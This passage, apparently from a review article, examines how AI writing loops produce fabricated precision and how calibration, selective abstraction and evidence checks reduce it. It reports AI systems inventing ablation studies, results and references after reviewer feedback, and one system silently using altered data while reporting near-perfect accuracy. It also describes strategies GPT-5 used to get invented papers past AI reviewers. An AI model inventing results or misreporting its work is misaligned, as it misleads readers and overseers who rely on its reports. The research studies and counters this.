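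The finding shows that, in this group, a loop returning its highest-scoring paper would have returned a less accurate one. We can't conclude that inventing numbers raised the scores, because the author chose partly by checking papers against the results, so the rejected papers would tend to contain more errors whatever their scores. A fairer test would count inventions in all 18 papers and see whether the count rises with the score.

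### Two attempted fixes

The developers first tried to fix this with an instruction for cases where feedback called for a new experiment or for data the writing agent didn't have: "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." The agent still tended to invent them. A similar instruction had made no difference to GPT-5.5 on the required forms.

The second fix was to give the agent structured summaries of the experimental results, describing each setting and its outcome in detail. Miyai and colleagues considered this particularly important because, even with the instruction, the agent kept inventing results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. They also had software convert the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. They give no before-and-after counts, so the size of either improvement is unknown.

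It makes sense that the summaries helped more. An agent with a full record can answer a complaint about missing ablations by adding a real one that it had left out, much as the writer of the charging brief added the figure from its source. But no record can supply a study that the system never ran, and inventions remained in those cases. The researchers checked the three chosen papers against the code and results and found several descriptions of side experiments that never took place, spread across at least two of the papers. These tended to be in the ablation and analysis sections, where even a careful reader might miss them.

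Invented references were easier to prevent. While revising, the agent had sometimes added nonexistent papers to its bibliography. The developers made it retrieve every new reference from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and cite only from the verified list. None of the three checked papers cited a nonexistent work, although some citations were irrelevant to the text around them.

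### A writer that can run the missing experiment

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026) describe a system whose writer can do what the reviewer asks. They gave an AI scientist 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, along with each paper's code and reviews. ICLR had rejected 25 of the papers and narrowly accepted 5. The AI scientist could edit the code, add comparisons, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript. After each of five rounds, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions read the new manuscript, searched the literature and wrote a review.

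The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. The weaknesses in execution include the kind of complaint that led Jr. AI Scientist to invent studies.

Unlike most studies of loops, this one also included a comparison condition in which the AI scientist had the same tools but, instead of fresh reviews, received the same general instruction each round to criticise its own work. Papers in this condition improved much less than those revised with fresh reviews, so the reviewers' comments contributed something beyond the chance to try again.

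The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each, but picking the best of five inflates the gain because the scores fluctuate between rounds. For the ten papers whose scores Vats and colleagues report in full, the average was 5.3 for the original, 6.6 for the best revision and only 5.8 for the last one. A separate AI reviewer, which never guided the revisions, also gave the best revisions higher scores on average (6.15, compared with 5.50 for the originals).

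None of this shows that the new numbers were real. The reviewer saw only the manuscript, and its instructions left code auditing to "other reviewers", which don't appear in the system. Vats and colleagues checked 23 papers that the reviewer had cited in its novelty objections, and all of them existed. But they don't describe checking the scientist's reported results against its code or logs. An invented ablation study would have looked the same to this reviewer as a real one, so we can't assume that all 128 resolved weaknesses were honestly repaired.

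One printed review shows that a critic can spot unsupported precision from the text alone. The revised paper reported perfect scores for four methods of detecting tampered inputs to an image model. The reviewer didn't know the true scores, but it pointed out that the test had only 15 queries, too few to distinguish 1.00 from 0.99. It asked for further tests on other datasets, which this writer could run, rated the paper 6 out of 10 and recommended acceptance.

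### A reviewer that reruns the study

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave the reviewer access to the results as well. In five consecutive runs, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, ran a study and wrote a paper, on topics such as mapping small wetlands from satellite data. The agent had to keep its plans, results and code, and a single command that regenerates every reported number without calling an AI model. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, worked on a copy of these records and reran the study before commenting.

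The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five first drafts. It objected mainly to how the drafts presented those numbers. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another described an effect as a finding even though control tests with scrambled data had produced changes just as large.

In the second case, the agent rewrote its main result to say that the effect "was not established". Across the five papers, the agent fully accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly accepted the other 11. A critic with access to the evidence can therefore lead an agent to make a weaker claim as well as a more detailed one.

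These results are limited evidence about revision. The reviewer checked drafts written before the agent received its comments, whereas Jr. AI Scientist invented its studies after receiving comments. Nobody reviewed the papers again after revision, so a similar problem could have gone unnoticed then. Rerunning the agent's own code also reproduces any mistakes in it. Fujimura can't tell how much the reviewer contributed, because there were only five runs and all of them included the reviewer.

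### What reviewers notice in invented papers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI reviewers spot fabrication when they have only the manuscript. GPT-5 used five persuasion strategies to write papers about experiments that nobody had run. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The looser one was the score at which human reviewers had an estimated 50% chance of accepting a paper.

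| Strategy | Accepted (stricter) | Accepted (looser) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Add precise statistics and tidy tables | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
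| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The often-quoted 82% figure is the highest in the table and comes from one strategy at the looser threshold. But even the least successful strategy did about as well at the stricter threshold as real submissions to the conference.

The second strategy, which added exact p-values, confidence intervals and error bars, is the closest to fabricated precision. Papers that used it did better than papers that were only polished. But Jiang and colleagues did not test invented papers that used none of the strategies, so the table can't show how much the precise statistics contributed. They also did not revise the papers using the reviews, so the study tests what graders accept but not what loops produce.

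Noticing a problem often made little difference to the reviewers' verdict. o3 flagged some papers with precise statistics for integrity concerns, but gave 52% of those it flagged a score high enough for acceptance. In the expected-score model for the clinic memo, an invented figure loses points only if the critic notices the error and penalises it, and these reviewers sometimes noticed a problem without penalising it.

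Asking the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication didn't solve this. On a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The published rates combine real and invented papers, so it isn't clear which group benefited. The best detector, o3, caught 82% of the invented papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing when they combined the check with a review. Newer models may do better, but they still couldn't check a manuscript against result files they don't have.

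### Why access to the results seems to matter

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on access to logs and code. It audits research projects from two AI systems for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and selective reporting. For each fault, the audit used 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, then from the paper with the logs and code.

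In the version published in 2026, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.7% from the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% with the workflow records. The 2025 preprint has lower figures, 51.4% and 74.0%, but the same pattern. Accuracy rose most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%. Some of these faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand.

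None of the four faults is an invented number, so the percentages may not apply to invented ablations, which might be easier to catch because no run in the logs would match them.

Even with the records, this auditor would raise many false alarms. In the preprint, it caught 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. If it saw only the paper, about 11% would be correct, which is hardly better than picking projects at random.

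A writer that can run experiments or consult a full record can answer a request for detail honestly, and a critic that can see the results can catch a dishonest answer. Jr. AI Scientist's writer could not run new experiments once the writing had begun, and its reviewers could not see the results. AppliedScientist's writer could run new experiments, but its reviewer saw only the text. In Fujimura's system, the writer could run experiments and the reviewer could rerun them.

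The outcomes seem to improve in that order, but we can't conclude from three systems that access was the reason. The systems used different models, and those in Fujimura's system are about a year newer than those in Jr. AI Scientist. Their developers also looked for different things. Miyai and colleagues compared their system's papers with the code and results and found invented content. Vats and colleagues don't describe such a comparison, so the fact that they report no invented content is weak evidence that there was none.

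AI systems with access to the evidence can also get their numbers wrong. Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated an earlier system, The AI Scientist, which runs its own experiments. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, four of its seven manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numerical results.

Luo and colleagues observed a subtler problem in that system's successor. They gave it datasets in which they had secretly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that accuracy on those labels could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, the system reported 97% or more. It had used a subset of the data or generated its own, and some of its papers didn't mention this. The figures may have been correct for the data it used, but readers of those papers would take them as results on the original dataset.

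Reviewers also have to check what they have access to. Anyone can look up the title of a cited paper, yet false references regularly get through. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of non-existent references by measuring how far unmatched citations had risen above their pre-ChatGPT level. They estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions pass the preprint site's moderation, which isn't designed to audit references. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

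## Revising towards less detail when confidence is low

Even when a critique-and-refine loop has no way to look a fact up, the writer can avoid fabricated precision by giving a less detailed answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Answering "1958" would have avoided the error and, unlike "I don't know", still given the year, which the model seems to get right.

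People often give less detail when they are unsure, as when someone who can't remember a date says "the mid-eighties". Language models usually don't do this unprompted, so researchers have tried to get them to do it, either by adding a revision step or through training.

### Giving credit for coarser answers

Most tests of factual knowledge accept only the most specific answer, so when the expected answer is a full date in 1958, "1958" scores no better than "1985". Yona and colleagues added coarser correct answers to about 12,000 questions, in an approach called GRANOLA ("granularity of labels"). For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. The answer's informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is its position on the list and λ sets how quickly informativeness falls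 as answers get coarser.

They also proposed a way to produce such answers, called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times with some randomness. The method then uses a second prompt to get the most specific answer consistent with all of the replies, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. For Bils, that gives "1958".

With a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50% to a little over a third. Letting the model say "I don't know" cut them about as much, but the model then declined 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. Under DRAG, the model more often gave a coarser but correct answer instead. Such answers made up 20% of its replies, up from 5% when it was allowed to say "I don't know".

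Yona and colleagues also report that DRAG's accuracy rises by nearly 20 points when coarser answers count as correct, so the gain partly reflects the change in scoring. They warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could say "Russia" because a name sounds Russian, without knowing anything about the person.

### Selective Abstraction, step by step

DRAG was designed for short answers to single questions. A biography or memo contains dozens of claims, and the writer may be sure of some and not others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, describe Selective Abstraction, a method for longer texts in which one model does all the writing and rating.

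1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into single claims, each giving one fact about one thing. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains separate claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold θ, it writes a ladder of less specific versions, each of which must follow from the one before. A date might go from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century". The model then rates its confidence in each version, taking its rating of the original claim into account.
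5. The procedure keeps the most specific version whose rating is above θ, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
6. The model combines the surviving claims into a new text without adding facts.

In one example, a Qwen model described the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral charity campaign. With the threshold at 90, revision changed "1.1 million videos" in one week to "more than one million", and "17 million participants" to "a large number of participants". With the threshold at 95, it removed both details.

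Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in the ladders by hand, and in 96% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

### Measuring what the revision gains and loses

Goren and colleagues measure a text's risk as the share of its claims that lack support:

R = 1 − (supported claims / all claims).

An AI fact-checker searched Wikipedia to decide which claims had support. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 500.

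Coverage is the share of the original information that the revised text keeps. To measure the information in a claim, the researchers estimate how far it narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type).

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information, "born in England" carries 0.28, and "is a person" carries none. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information.

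Coverage counts the detail in the original text whether or not it is true, so removing an invented date lowers coverage as much as removing a correct one. It is therefore better understood as a measure of how much detail the revised text keeps than of how much accurate information it keeps.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means less risk on average for the same amount of detail.

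### How it compared with deleting and rewriting

The tests used five models: GPT-5.2, two open models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) and two Qwen3 models. The models answered 183 biography requests from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on varied subjects from the LongFact benchmark. The table gives the average advantage of Selective Abstraction over seven alternatives. For the first two, which have a full curve, the advantage is how much smaller the area under its curve was. For the other five, it is how many percentage points lower its risk was at the same coverage.

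| Alternative | Biographies | Varied subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete claims below the threshold | 20.7% smaller area | 13.2% smaller area |
| Rewrite each low-confidence claim, without a ladder | 7.1% smaller area | 8.3% smaller area |
| Ask the model to revise its whole answer once | 11.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Ask it to revise repeatedly (four rounds) | 19.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Ask for detail that fits its uncertainty while writing | 12.0 points | 9.6 points |
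| DRAG with five samples | 16.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Chain-of-verification (draft, then verify) | 15.6 points | 20.6 points |

The largest gain over deleting claims was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 11.64 to 7.49. This relative improvement is averaged over many thresholds, so it doesn't mean that a typical text had a third fewer errors.

Rewriting claims one at a time, without a ladder, did almost as well as the full method, and equally well with gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging each claim separately, and the ladder adds a smaller improvement.

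Of these methods, revising the whole answer is the closest to a critique-and-refine loop. The researchers gave the model its own answer and told it to remove or generalise anything it wasn't confident about. Unlike the clinic critic, this instruction pushes towards less detail, but it still did worse on average than Selective Abstraction, even when repeated. In a smaller test with the two gpt-oss models, the researchers added a required confidence of 10%, 50% or 90% to the instruction. The results barely changed, so stating a threshold in the instruction did not make the models apply it.

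Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, tested a similar method that rates each claim by how well the available evidence supports it rather than by the model's stated confidence. The method then keeps the claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or omits it. The scoring gave 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser version and 0 for an omission, and deducted 1 point for an unsupported claim.

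On 11,705 claims drafted by GPT-5.4, the average score rose from 0.846 for the original drafts to 0.902 with deletion alone and 0.913 when coarser versions were also allowed. Deletion accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement. The drafts were already 92% supported, so few claims needed correction. The 0.913 score came from thresholds tuned on held-out data. With fixed thresholds, the score was only 0.852 because the method gave up too much supported detail.

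### An accuracy guarantee from a calibration set

The model's ratings may be too high, so fewer than 90% of the claims that survive a threshold of 90 may be true. A developer can correct for this by testing the method on questions with known answers (a calibration set) and choosing the setting that achieves the accuracy they want.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make uncertain answers less specific without asking the model how confident it is. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. GPT-4o then wrote a claim for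 each set that was broad enough to cover all the answers in it.

The remaining choice is λ, the number of the 100 sampled answers that a claim must cover. A larger λ gives vaguer claims that are more often right. The researchers tried different values on the calibration questions and used a statistical test to find those that satisfy

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and α is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky calibration set. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range for both question sets tested.

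The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for any particular answer, and it assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. The error limits can also be loose. On SimpleQA, they ranged from 95% down to 55%. The grader did not penalise generality, so a claim could count as correct while giving very little information.

A company that writes thousands of similar memos could build a suitable calibration set, but someone writing one memo about clinics probably couldn't. Some evidence suggests that thresholds still work on new material. When Goren and colleagues set thresholds on varied subjects and applied them to biographies, the risk stayed broadly near its target, though the trade-off between risk and detail was worse.

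Jiang and colleagues also tried asking Llama to make a claim vaguer until it reached a given level of confidence. Whatever level they requested, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". It removed more detail than necessary when the requested level was modest, and didn't generalise enough when the level was high. This is probably because the request doesn't specify which details are doubtful. Sampling helps identify them, because the doubtful details are the ones that change from answer to answer.

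### Training models to choose the level of detail

These methods all add work after the first draft. Selective Abstraction took 281 seconds per answer with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 109 for an ordinary answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained four models to give an answer with a suitable level of detail the first time.

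Their main training data covered the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers agreed on. If the answers gave different birthdays for Einstein but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they agreed on nothing, it usually learned to answer "I don't know". For other kinds of question, the researchers tested which correct answers the model could pick out from among wrong ones.

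They scored dates by how far an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years, on a logarithmic scale where an exact day earns 1. By their formula, a correct month earns about 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses a point at any level of detail, and declining to answer scores zero. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give an exact date only if it is at least 77% sure of the day.

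The table shows average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "Fixed level" means cutting every date down to the same level of detail, such as the year. The researchers chose the level afterwards to give the best result for each model.

| Model | Untrained | Asked to match detail to confidence | DRAG | Fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
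| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training helped all four models, but only Ministral and Qwen clearly beat the fixed level of detail. The fixed level, though crude, did surprisingly well because many wrong dates contained the right year. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%.

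The largest model, Gemma, gained less from training. For places of birth and death, it did best when simply asked to match its detail to its confidence, scoring 33.0, compared with 19.2 untrained and 16.5 after training. Asking may therefore work better with more capable models than the results for Llama suggest.

Training Gemma to give less specific answers also taught it to answer when it should have declined. Ellinger and Groh compared the original and trained models on types of questions left out of the training. The trained model lost 1,103 of these comparisons, and in 916 of them it gave a wrong answer where the original gave none.

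### Applying it to the clinic memo

Suppose the critic has asked for a precise statistic and the memo now says that 47.3% of small clinics take bookings online. The following ladder is based on the same beliefs as before (an 80% chance spread evenly from one third to two thirds), with the other 20% split equally above and below that range.

| Version | Writer's confidence |
|---|---|
| "47.3%" | 5% at most |
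| "between 40% and 55%" | 36% |
| "between one third and two thirds" | 80% |
| "more than one third" | 90% |
| "some" | almost 100% |

With a threshold of 75, the memo includes the range. At 85, it includes "more than one third", which is still more informative than the original "many". At 95, only "some" is left, and the sentence may be dropped because the instructions for rebuilding the text are to omit vague statements.

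On the logarithmic scale that Ellinger and Groh use for dates, the range would keep only about 16% of the information in a percentage given to one decimal place. The writer never had the other 84%, so the loss is not as heavy as it looks.

The revision should come after the last round of criticism. Otherwise the critic will respond to the range by requesting a precise statistic again. The confidence ratings should also come from a fresh session that is given the writer's notes but not the earlier rounds, where the critic may have praised the invented figure. Checking the claim against the notes, as Huang and colleagues do, seems safer. The notes contain no survey, so "47.3%" would fail the check however confident the writer was.

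### When the confidence ratings are wrong

Selective Abstraction can make a claim less specific only when the model doubts it. In tests with gpt-oss-120b on biographies, a true claim had a higher confidence rating than a false one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings are accurate enough to be useful, but many false claims still get high ones.

A biography of the film director George Cukor shows both outcomes. The model, gpt-oss-20b, first wrote that he was born on August 4, 1899, and died on August 11, 1993. With a threshold of 75, the revision changed the birth date to "in the 1890s", which is correct, since he was born in July 1899. But it kept the exact date of death, which is more than ten years too late.

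Stated confidence varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It scored the replies by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The score also improves when a model knows more, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

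*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This miscalibration would make Selective Abstraction keep too much detail about obscure facts and remove detail unnecessarily from familiar ones.

Giving a range instead of an exact figure doesn't help if the range is too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI estimated quantities such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges were no more reliable when it was asked for 99% confidence than for 90%. Widening the ranges using questions with known answers fixed the problem. These are older models, but the result is a reason to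 be cautious about the clinic writer's "80% sure", on which the whole ladder depends.

Sampling doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, but it can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date 20 times out of 20. Ellinger and Groh's method would then train it to repeat the error with full precision, because the method checks only whether the answers agree.

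Deciding on each claim separately can also distort a text even when the individual claims are accurate. The first account of the Ice Bucket Challenge put the money raised at "$115 million in just eight weeks" plus another $2.8 million during the 2010s. The revised versions dropped the larger sum and kept the smaller one, so a reader would conclude that the campaign raised $2.8 million in total. Such cases may be rare. When Goren and colleagues traced 114 links between claims in ten biographies, only four left a claim unclear after revision. But that check looked for claims that had lost their context, so it may have missed cases like this one, where the remaining claim is clear but misleading.

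### Statements too vague to be wrong

A high threshold can produce sentences that are true but useless. At a threshold of 98, the Cukor biography ends by saying that "Cukor was an older adult" at the end of his life. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence, and it sensibly changed one man's date of birth from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994". At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

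Like the earlier answer of "between 0% and 100%", such sentences score well when only accuracy counts, and giving credit for detail may not be enough to prevent them. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with a baseline that always gave a generic reply, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. A correct answer beat a wrong one, and if both were correct, the more specific one won. The generic reply won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not, because it was almost never wrong.

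The equivalent in the clinic memo would be "some clinics take bookings online", which is harder to notice than an invented figure because nothing in it is false.

### Readers who need a number

To test whether revision made answers less useful to readers, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and revised answers and choose the more useful one. The revised answer won 58 times, the original won 21 times, and 21 pairs were ties. Among the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the revised answer won only 3 times and lost 12. In many of those losses, both versions were about equally correct and the original contained more detail. The case for reducing detail therefore depends on how many errors a draft contains.

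The judges were asked to take the reader's point of view, but unlike a reader setting a budget for booking software, they didn't have to act on the answers. If the memo says "between one third and two thirds", that reader still has to enter a single number in a spreadsheet and will probably pick the midpoint. The writer could have given a better estimate if the notes pointed towards one end of the range.

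Selective Abstraction replaces the number with something coarser, so it can't produce the most helpful answer here, which would be "probably about half, though it could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and this is an estimate, not a survey result". In the advice experiments, people were slightly more willing to follow a forecast given in a similar format.

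## Changing what the critic asks for and how answers are scored

Cutting detail after the last round repairs a draft that the loop has damaged. A developer can also change the loop itself by rewording the critic's request, giving the critic a way to check the reply, or scoring replies differently. The first two changes work while the loop runs. The third needs questions with known answers, so it mostly suits training and testing.

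### Rewording the request

The clinic writer cannot honestly comply with the request "Add precise statistics." A better request is "Give a figure only with its source. Otherwise give a range, or say what is unknown." The table shows how a critic should rank the writer's three possible replies.

| Reply | Rank | The critic's next comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Between one third and two thirds of small clinics take bookings online, judging by scattered reports. No survey was available." | First | "Which reports?" |
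| "Many small clinics take bookings online, but no figure was available." | Second | "Do your notes support even a rough range?" |
| "47.3% of small clinics take bookings online." | Last | "Give the source or remove the figure." |

A figure with a source the critic can open would rank above all three replies. If the writer has no basis for a range, the second reply should rank first, so the critic has to ask what the range is based on.

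In the expected-score model, the new request means an unsourced figure gets no credit for its detail. Even a critic who never catches a false number would then score the range at 0.6, the admission at 0.2 and the unsourced figure at 0. A figure with an invented source would still get that credit unless someone looks up the source.

None of the loop experiments described earlier tested this wording. Related evidence suggests that asking for something specific works better than a general appeal for honesty. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write paragraphs covering particular facts about people, companies, films and other subjects. The prompt included "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about." The researchers counted a fact as unknown if the model failed to answer correctly in five attempts. The models flagged only 0.8% to 6% of their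 unknown facts in the paragraphs. These are older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Asking for a specific confidence level seems to help more. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had models forecast quantities, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, as ranges. Without a stated confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Asking for 90% confidence raised this to 75%, and Opus 4.6 improved from 67% to 74%. The ranges also scored better on a measure that penalises width, so the models weren't just widening every range.

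*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared how decisive a model's wording was with how often it gave the same answer when asked again. A plain instruction to express uncertainty barely improved the match. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence improved it by up to 61%.

A more promising request to the clinic writer would therefore be "Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the true share, and say what you based it on."

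### Checking from memory

A critic can test a draft by asking about its claims without showing the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which one model performs every step.

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims.
3. It answers the questions. In the stricter versions, it can't see the draft while doing so.
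4. It rewrites the draft to fit those answers.

In one example, a model was asked for politicians born in New York City, and its draft included Hillary Clinton. When asked where Clinton was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 65B on 56 questions of this kind. The share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 29% when the draft was in the model's context while it answered the check questions, and to 36% when the draft was left out. Models tend to repeat their own errors when those errors are in their context. Most of the improvement came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

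For the clinic memo, the critic could ask a fresh session what share of small clinics take bookings online. If the answer is 31% once and 62% the next time, the model is guessing. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training a model to run a similar check on itself by answering a reworded question and abstaining if its answers disagree.

Agreement proves much less, since a model can repeat a false figure it has learned. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and lists this as the main limitation of Chain-of-Verification, because the checks draw on the same knowledge as the draft. A critic with the same knowledge as the writer can catch slips, as with Clinton's birthplace, but it can't supply a survey that neither has seen.

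### Checking against outside evidence

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) added a search step. The system writes questions about a finished text, searches the web for each one, and keeps the most relevant passage. A model then decides whether the text and the passage give the same answer to the question. If they disagree, the system edits the text as little as possible.

One worked example in the system's prompts concerns the nasal cycle, in which congestion alternates between the nostrils. The original text says that they switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives an average of about two hours, based on a small study, and the edit replaces the number. But the quoted passage doesn't mention sleep, so the corrected sentence ("When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours") still claims more than its source supports. Gao and colleagues also warn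 that a claim can match its source and be false if the source is wrong.

This system might well leave "47.3%" in the clinic memo, because it edits only when it finds a disagreement, and there may be no page with a different figure. The clinic critic should instead have the writer remove unsupported figures by default.

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a checker that compares spoken legal and clinical claims with retrieved documents and can answer that a claim is "not covered". On 141 test claims, it was right 80.1% of the time and gave a definite but wrong verdict only 5 times. It recognised all 16 claims that the documents didn't cover. Without the documents, the same model gave 20 definite but wrong verdicts, because its own knowledge of state traffic law was "confident and often wrong". This is direct evidence that a critic needs information beyond what the model already knows.

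How the critic makes the comparison also matters. When the CLAIMGATE prompt asked directly for a verdict, the model made 13 serious errors even with the documents. When the prompt instead had it restate the claim, quote the relevant passage, and then match the two, it made only 5. Overall accuracy was the same, because the second version left more claims undecided.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had based on misleadingly worded tool output. The verifiers rejected all 46 when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, but they accepted some when either condition was not met. A clinic critic who asks only "does the memo cite a survey?" could also accept a false claim.

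Checkers also disagree with each other. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports running two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which uses AI to answer questions from Reddit comments. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. A developer who relied on either checker could be badly wrong about how often the system invents things.

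Checks may also be weakest where fabricated precision is subtle. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI-written medical notes. A verification panel confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 6% of suspected omissions. Suspicions that a note presented a plan or possibility as definite were also among the least often confirmed. Some of those suspicions were probably mistaken, but overstated certainty is also harder to prove than a wrong number.

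### What checking costs

The fees for having a model check claims are low. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a fee of $149.82 for a GPT model to judge 27,751 medical claims, or about half a cent each. At that rate, checking a memo with 20 claims would cost about 11 cents per round. Finding the evidence for the whole set took 5 to 24 hours, depending on the search method, and required a large computer. For most memos, the delay and the need for a trustworthy collection of documents will be bigger obstacles than the fees. *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that checking finer parts of a claim improves quality but takes more computing and time.

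A verifier can save time by searching selectively. *EAVer* (2026) describes one that rates its confidence in each claim and searches only if a group of related claims includes a low-confidence one. It may therefore never look up a false claim that it rated as high-confidence. In a critique-and-refine loop, it would be safer to look up every new figure regardless of confidence.

Checking can also remove true statements. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) counts the verdicts that a change of method corrects ("repairs") separately from those it makes wrong ("damages"). A developer testing a new critic should do the same, because the critic could delete many correct figures and still show a small net gain.

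### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

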